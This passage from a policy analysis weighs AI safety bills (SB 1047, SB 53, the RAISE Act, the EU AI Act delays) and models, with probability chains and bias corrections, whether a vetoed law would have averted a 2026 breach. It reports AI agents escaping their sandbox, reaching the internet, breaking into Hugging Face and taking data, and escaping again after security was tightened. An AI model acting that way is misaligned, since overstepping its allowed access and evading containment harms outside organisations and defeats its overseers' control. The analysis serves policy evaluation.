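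The June version still had a gap because it applied only to models that a company developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale there, but OpenAI used the research model only internally, and that model did most of the damage. OpenAI could have argued that it had to report only the smaller part of the incident to New York. If the duty applied, the report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have been due on 23 July, as under SB 1047.

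Whether the sponsors gave up too much depends on what Hochul would have done if they had refused. Both houses had passed the bill with more than the two thirds needed to override a veto, which gave the sponsors more bargaining power than Wiener had in California. But New York's legislators very rarely override a governor, and many who voted for the bill might not have defied her over it. A veto was a serious possibility, and it would have left New York without even the weakened bill.

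### Postponement in Europe and Colorado

An amendment that delays a law keeps every duty in the text but postpones when some of them start. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, would have applied its rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules were due to start, and delayed them by 16 months and the second group by 12.

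The European Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed to prove compliance were not ready. In July 2025, companies including Airbus and ASML had asked for a two-year pause. Digital-rights groups opposed the change as a retreat from protections the EU had already agreed to. The Commission's argument is good because a company that has to guess what the rules require may spend heavily on the wrong precautions. But it supports a delay only until the standards are ready, and the new dates are fixed regardless of when that happens.

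To value the lost months, an analyst has to subtract the protection that other laws already provide. European data-protection law limits fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and equality law bans discrimination in hiring, whether by a person or a program. The delay mainly postpones the AI Act's extra requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It has little to do with the risks SB 1047 addressed, because the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

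The delay may weaken the Act even after the duties begin. The original Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. The Commission proposed moving this cut-off along with the starting date. A hiring system launched in early 2027 could then stay exempt until its design changed significantly.

Colorado shows a larger danger, which is that a delayed law can be weakened before it takes effect. Governor Polis signed the state's law on AI discrimination in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Consumer advocates wanted to keep its protections, while technology companies wanted narrower duties. When negotiations failed in August 2025, the legislature moved the start to 30 June 2026. Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original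 duties never applied.

The delay was five months on paper, but the loss was most of the law. An analyst should therefore add the risk of repeal. Suppose a duty is worth 1 point a month over the five years from its original start:

Expected loss = months of delay + (extra chance of repeal × months remaining)

If a five-month delay raises the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 5 + 0.2 × 55, or 16 points, 11 of which come from the added risk of repeal. That added risk is hard to estimate. Polis had wanted changes from the beginning, so Colorado might have replaced its law even if it had started on time. But by then companies would have paid to comply, which would have weakened their case for a replacement.

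### What a concession can buy

So far the comparison has assumed that the stronger version would have become law. If it might have failed, each version should be valued by multiplying its chance of enactment, p, by its value if enacted, v:

Expected value = p × v

A strong bill worth 100 points with a 30 per cent chance of passing has an expected value of 30 points. A weaker bill worth 40 points with a 90 per cent chance has an expected value of 36, so it is the better choice, although it would provide less than half the benefit. The strong bill would be the better choice if its chance of passing were above 36 per cent, so a sponsor who is unsure whether that chance is 30 or 40 per cent can't be confident about which to choose.

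The same calculation can show whether a single concession was worthwhile. Suppose SB 53 was worth 42 points with audits from 2030 and 40 without them, and had an 85 per cent chance of becoming law with them. Dropping the audits would have been worthwhile if it raised that chance above 89.25 per cent, because 42 × 0.85 = 40 × 0.8925. An increase of just over four percentage points is plausible. The Center for AI Safety thought SB 53 more likely to be signed because it was limited to transparency and followed the working group's recommendations. The changes to reporting are harder to defend if they removed more value than dropping the audits did, as the July 2026 breach suggests.

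These sums leave out what happens next. A legislature can return to the subject after a veto, and it can also strengthen a weak law. Suppose that a strong law passed a few years late is worth only half as much. It would then add 50 points where there was no law, or 30 where the weak law already existed. If nothing passes now, let the chance of a strong law later be 40 per cent. The strong bill then scores:

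0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 50 = 44

The weak bill's score depends on r, the chance that legislators strengthen it later:

0.9 × (40 + r × 30) + 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 38 + 27r

| Effect of the weak law on later reform | r | Strong bill | Weak bill | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks it | 0% | 44 | 38 | Strong |
| Leaves the chance unchanged | 40% | 44 | 48.8 | Weak |
| Makes it easier | 60% | 44 | 54.2 | Weak |

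The two bills are equally valuable when r is about 22 per cent. With these figures, a sponsor should hold out for the strong bill only if passing the weak one would nearly halve the chance of later reform.

Eleveld and Jaisimha worried that after passing a diluted SB 1047, legislators would ignore AI in later sessions, believing the bill "took care of all that". Newsom's office showed a trace of this in September 2026, when it answered critics of the veto by pointing to SB 53. Newsom still ordered a review of the law that same month, but without the breach, the weaker law might have lasted much longer.

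SB 53 also affected other states, in opposite directions. Illinois legislators borrowed from it and added the yearly audits that California had dropped. In New York, it gave Hochul a milder, ready-made text on which to model changes to the RAISE Act. A full valuation of the concessions in SB 53 would therefore count some of the Illinois audits as benefits and some of what New York lost as harms.

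## Correct for hindsight and combine the estimates

Several clauses that legislators removed look more valuable now than they did before the July 2026 breach. Part of that change is justified, because the breach showed what AI agents can do. But people who know how something ended also find it hard to remember how uncertain it once was. An analyst should check for this error before multiplying the estimates together, because it can distort every one of them.

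### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) describes experiments from 1975 in which students in Israel read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending without knowing which was true. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that stated one of the endings as fact, a different one for each group, so three groups read a false ending.

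Students who read that the British won gave a British victory a 57 per cent chance on average, compared with 34 per cent among those who read no ending. Students who read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students who read an ending rated it more likely than those who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

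The ending students read also changed which facts they considered important. One fact in the account was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students who read that the Gurkhas won.

Trying to ignore the ending did not help much. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were told to answer as if they had not, but they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who had not read it. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who had read no ending. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

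Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. Chen and colleagues also replicated a related experiment from 1977, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is probably real, but its size is too uncertain for an analyst to correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

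Hindsight bias can favour either side of the debate over SB 1047. It helps the bill's supporters if the breach now looks obvious, because it then seems that any auditor would have found the weak sandbox, any engineer would have stopped the run on 27 June, and Newsom should have seen the breach coming in 2024. It helps opponents if the breach now looks inevitable, because it then seems that no law could have stopped it. Opponents also benefit if SB 53 looks inevitable, because the veto then seems to have delayed a California law by only a year.

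The breach has also changed which parts of the bill people talk about. Shutdown rules and incident reports now seem central, while the arguments of 2024 were largely about open models and companies leaving the state. Memories of those arguments are unreliable too. In a study Fischhoff describes, people estimated how likely various events were on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. The 2024 writings of Wiener, Khanna and others are therefore better evidence of what they expected than their comments to Mission Local in September 2026.

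California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how easily this kind of language appears after an accident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI prefers "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times, which makes the breach sound like new information. Each description suits the side that uses it. The state has a fair case, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents get online weeks earlier, but it still has to show that those warnings stood out from other alerts that led to nothing. Even if OpenAI could have foreseen the attack in June 2026, Newsom may not have been able to in September 2024.

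### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person deciding knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told American students about decisions, the known odds and the results. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

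| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5 points higher, depending on the type of decision |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for the decision and 3.4 for competence |
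| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble on their behalf | 18 became more willing and 1 less; after a bad result, 5 became more willing and 20 less |

Baron and Hershey asked some of the students in the first experiment whether the result should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but they still showed the bias. This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was smaller, but still there, among the 44 people who said the result should not count. The study tested only one scenario, so the effect may differ in size for political decisions.

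After the breach, outcome bias makes the veto look worse than it did in 2025, when nothing comparable had happened. It can also make a bad decision look better. The agents took code and data but hurt nobody, so OpenAI's choice to let the run continue on 27 June may seem less careless than it would have if the same agents had shut down a hospital.

The third experiment most resembles a veto, because it also tested how people judge an option that someone turned down. Students rated a choice 5 points higher when the experimenters told them that the rejected gamble would have paid less than the chosen one. But nobody will ever learn how SB 1047 would have turned out, so supporters can imagine that it would have worked, and opponents that it would have failed.

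Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, and that it can improve forecasts of similar events. Suppose that in 2024 an analyst thought developers' containment of their models was equally likely to be weak or strong. The analyst put the chance of a serious break-in by the end of 2026 at 60 per cent if containment was weak and 10 per cent if it was strong, which gave an overall forecast of 35 per cent. After a break-in, the probability that containment was weak rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 86 per cent. If nothing else changes, the forecast for another period of the same length rises to about 53 per cent, and legislators should use that figure when writing the next bill. Anyone judging Newsom's decision should still use 35 per cent, the forecast at the time he made it.

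### Which incidents the public hears about

Analysts can study only the incidents they know about, and those are mostly the ones that companies choose to disclose. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. If the allegation is right, which no court has tested, the public knew of about a third at most. Even a full count would include only the incidents the company had noticed. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, warn that some AI failures go unreported and others are never noticed.

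The known incidents are also unlikely to be typical. An incident with an outside victim is harder to keep quiet. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had linked its own agents to it. A company that searches its logs and publishes the results will also seem more dangerous than one that never looks.

The estimate can change greatly depending on which incidents are counted. Suppose a bill would have prevented 8 of 80 incidents, or 10 per cent. If the public knows of only 27 incidents, including 6 of those 8, the bill seems to prevent 22 per cent. By choosing just two incidents to discuss, an advocate can make the rate seem to be 100 per cent, and a critic can make it seem zero.

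When a law is in force, nobody sees the accidents it prevents or the products it stops. After a veto, both exist, but the accidents are easier to recognise. A break-in makes headlines, and people can ask whether the bill would have prevented it, while a useful product that the bill would have stopped looks like any other. A veto therefore tends to leave supporters of the bill with better anecdotes, and a signature would have given opponents visible compliance costs to complain about.

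An analyst who counts only the damage from a mild incident may undervalue a law that would have prevented something much worse on another day. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed in the July breach was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK. Aliman and colleagues recommend also examining "downward counterfactuals", which are plausible worse versions of an incident, such as the agents tampering with models that other companies download. But an analyst who imagines only worse versions will overvalue the law, so it is fairer to include milder ones too, such as OpenAI's staff stopping the run in June.

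### Safeguards

Telling people about these biases is not enough. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which people could not avoid hindsight bias even after researchers explained it and encouraged them to avoid it. It compares the bias to an optical illusion, which persists even when the viewer knows it is an illusion. The procedure therefore has to limit how people can use their knowledge of the outcome.

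Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the viewpoint of the person who made it. For the veto, this means using only the evidence available on 29 September 2024. That evidence includes SB 1047's definition of a safety incident, which listed autonomous action by a model and a critical failure of controls, so the drafters had foreseen this type of event, though not when it would happen or to whom. It also includes the letter in which eight members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

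The date limit applies only to judging whether Newsom decided well. To estimate the effect of his decision, an analyst should use everything now known about how the agents escaped, but must not assume that people in the imagined world knew it too. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June 2026 could have read its logs up to that day, but could not have known that Hugging Face would be the target.

One way to enforce this is to copy Fischhoff's design. An organiser could give security engineers a disguised account of a developer's tests up to 7 July and ask what they would advise. Half of them would also read that the agents later broke into another company. If 70 per cent of the engineers who know the ending would advise stopping the tests, but only 40 per cent of the others would, the 40 per cent figure is the better guide to what an auditor would have advised. The breach is now so famous that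 many engineers would recognise it, so the method would work better for obscure incidents.

To avoid picking convenient cases, an analyst should write a rule for including incidents before looking at how the bill would have applied to them. The rule might cover every confirmed case in 2025 and 2026 in which a frontier developer's model entered another organisation's systems without permission. That would include the three cases Anthropic found in its test logs. International Business Times UK reports an allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. That case would count if OpenAI or the Australian government confirmed it. The analyst should keep incidents that SB 1047 would have missed because the model was too small or the event had no clear connection to critical harm.

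Finally, someone who disagrees with the analyst should argue the other side. A supporter of SB 1047 could write the most plausible history in which the bill became law and the breach still happened, and an opponent could write the most plausible one in which the law prevented the breach. Levy cites evidence that people who consider alternative histories become somewhat less likely to see the real one as inevitable. The exercise works best if each writer has to persuade the other side that the history is realistic.

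### The chain of probabilities

With these precautions in place, the analyst can combine the earlier estimates. For SB 1047 to have averted the breach, it had to be in force, apply to what OpenAI was doing, change OpenAI's conduct, and change it in a way that stopped the agents:

P(averted) = P(in force) × P(applies) × P(conduct changes) × P(change averts the breach)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The third covers only changes that SB 1047 would have caused beyond SB 53. The ranges in the table are illustrative. The last column shows the result when one probability moves across its range and the other three stay at their midpoints.

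| Link | Range | Main source of doubt | Chance that SB 1047 averts the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is in force | 0.6–0.9 | Lawsuits, Congress and later amendments | 6–9% |
| It applies | 0.5–0.9 | The size threshold and the link to critical harm | 6–10% |
| Conduct changes | 0.3–0.7 | How OpenAI would have read its duties | 5–11% |
| The change averts the breach | 0.1–0.5 | Whether better precautions would have held | 3–13% |

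Multiplying the low ends, the midpoints and the high ends gives three results:

- **Low:** 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009, or about 1 per cent
- **Middle:** 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.079, or about 8 per cent
- **High:** 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.284, or about 28 per cent

Even the high result is well short of "SB 1047 would have stopped the breach", although none of the midpoints is below 0.3.

The last link adds the most uncertainty to the result because its high end is five times its low end, while the first link's is only one and a half times. Further research on whether a court would have suspended SB 1047 could therefore move the answer by only a few percentage points. Using the earlier estimate of 64 per cent for the first link would lower the middle result from 8 to about 7 per cent. Finding out which precautions would have contained the agents would be more useful.

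The evidence so far favours the lower half of that last range. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, and the agents found another way onto the internet three days later. IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If better precautions had only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the July breach, the middle result would fall to about 5 per cent.

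The result also depends on how the analyst defines "conduct". The range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the third link fits a broad definition, which includes changes such as OpenAI hiring an auditor or writing a more specific protocol. Neither would have stopped the agents directly, so the fourth link has to be low. A narrower definition is that staff stop the run on 27 June and do not restart it until they have fixed the sandbox. The central estimate for stopping a test after a serious warning was a change of only 10 percentage points, but stopping would have had perhaps an 80 per cent chance of averting the breach. The result is then 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 4 per cent. It would be a mistake to combine the third link from the broad definition with the fourth from the narrow one. That gives 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 21 per cent, but no single change in conduct fits both links.

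### How wide the range should be

A range of 1 to 28 per cent exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors in the four links are unrelated. The result is 1 per cent only if all four links are at their low ends. If each has a one in ten chance of being that low, all four will be that low only 1 time in 10,000. A better method is to have a computer draw a random value from each range, multiply the four values, and repeat thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely, about nine in ten results fall between roughly 3 and 16 per cent.

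This narrower range still depends on the analyst's own ranges, which hindsight may have shifted. As a rough test, the analyst can use Fischhoff's finding that learning an outcome about doubled its odds. If hindsight has made the June warnings look too clear, the true odds of OpenAI changing its conduct might be half as high. The third link then falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the result drops from 8 to about 5 per cent. If hindsight has instead made the breach look too inevitable, the true odds that better precautions would have averted it might be twice as high. The fourth link then rises from 0.3 to 0.46, and the result becomes about 12 per cent. If both are true, the corrections cancel out and the result stays at about 8 per cent. Because the finding has had mixed replications, these figures show only how sensitive the estimate is to hindsight, and none of them is the corrected answer.

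### An easier outcome

The same method gives a much higher figure if the outcome is that the attorney general receives, by 23 July 2026, a report on the breach that OpenAI would not otherwise have sent. The ranges for the first two links stay the same. The third link becomes the chance that OpenAI files on time because of the law. A range of 0.7 to 0.95 seems reasonable, since the company had already made its role public by then. The fourth link is not needed because filing the report is itself the outcome.

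- **Low:** 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21
- **Middle:** 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.825 = 0.43
- **High:** 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77

SB 1047 was therefore more than five times as likely to produce this report as to avert the breach. The most important link is now whether the law applied, which alone moves the result from 31 to 56 per cent. Legal analysis of the phrase "increases the risk of a critical harm" would help more with this question than any investigation of the sandbox.

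An early warning needs its own estimate. OpenAI would have reported the agents' takeover of an internal service by 8 July only if the takeover itself counted as a safety incident. If the probability of that is 0.35 and the probability of OpenAI filing on time is 0.5, the chance of an early warning is 0.75 × 0.35 × 0.5, or 13 per cent. If such a report had a 5 per cent chance of leading the state to stop the tests before 11 July, the chance of averting the breach this way would be less than 1 per cent.

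### Correlated links and several routes

Multiplying midpoints can give too low an estimate if the links tend to be high or low together. Suppose two political climates are equally likely. In one, the public is worried about AI, so legislators leave SB 1047 intact, the attorney general enforces it and companies take it seriously. All four links are at their high ends, and the chance of averting the breach is 28 per cent. In the other, all four are at their low ends, and the chance is 1 per cent. The average chance is about 15 per cent, almost twice the 8 per cent that the midpoints give, even though each link's average is still its midpoint.

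The links can also be negatively correlated. A stricter version of the law would have been more likely to work but also more likely to provoke a lawsuit or an amendment. Suppose the law has either a 0.9 chance of being in force and a 0.1 chance of working, or a 0.6 chance of being in force and a 0.5 chance of working. With the other links at their midpoints, the average estimate falls slightly, to about 7 per cent. Positive and negative correlation are both plausible for SB 1047, but positive correlation could change the estimate far more. An analyst who suspects a strong correlation should make a separate estimate for each climate and average them.

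A law can also work by more than one route. An audit might have led OpenAI to build a stronger sandbox, or a written shutdown rule might have led staff to stop the run. Both routes need the law to be in force and to apply, so those two links should appear only once. Beyond them, the audit route has a chance of 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, and the shutdown route has a chance of 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

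0.75 × 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.08)] = 0.11

The routes probably overlap, because an auditor might have been the person who insisted on the shutdown rule. The total would stay at 8 per cent if the second route could succeed only where the first did, and rise to 12 per cent if the two could never succeed together. So adding routes raises the estimate only modestly unless one of them is strong by itself.

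A law can be useful even if it had only a low chance of averting any one breach. If SB 1047 had an average chance of 3 per cent of averting each of 80 incidents, it would have averted 2.4 of them on average. The averted incidents might have been mostly trivial, so the list should record how serious each incident was.

### A one-page reporting template

If an analyst publishes only the final percentage, readers cannot find the step they disagree with. The one-page form below uses the breach as its example.

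| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | SB 1047 would have averted the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face |
| Text and path to enactment | Final text; Newsom lets his deadline pass without acting |
| Comparator | SB 53, as in force in July 2026 |
| Question and evidence used | The effect of the veto; all evidence up to December 2026 |
| How the incident was chosen | Because it was prominent; no rule set in advance |
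| Conduct that changes | OpenAI hires an auditor or tightens its protocol, then strengthens its sandbox |
| Four links | 0.6–0.9; 0.5–0.9; 0.3–0.7; 0.1–0.5 |
| Result | About 8%, with a likely range of 3–16% |
| Most influential link | Whether the change would have stopped the agents |
| Hindsight test | 5–12% |
| Correlation and other routes | Up to about 15% if the links rise and fall together; 8–12% with a second route |
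| Cost on the same assumptions | Spending and research delays from the same change in conduct |
| Best opposing argument | OpenAI closed one escape route and the agents found another within days |
| Evidence that would change the result | OpenAI's records of the 27 June decision; tests of stricter sandboxes against similar agents |

The entry on how the incident was chosen is the weakest in this example. The breach became the test case for SB 1047 because it was alarming and seemed like something the bill would cover, so the 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how the law would have dealt with other incidents.

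Critics can use the same form. For the claim that SB 1047 would have driven a leading developer out of California, the third link would be the chance that the company left because of the law. The fourth would be the chance that it also moved jobs and research out of the state, not just its official headquarters.
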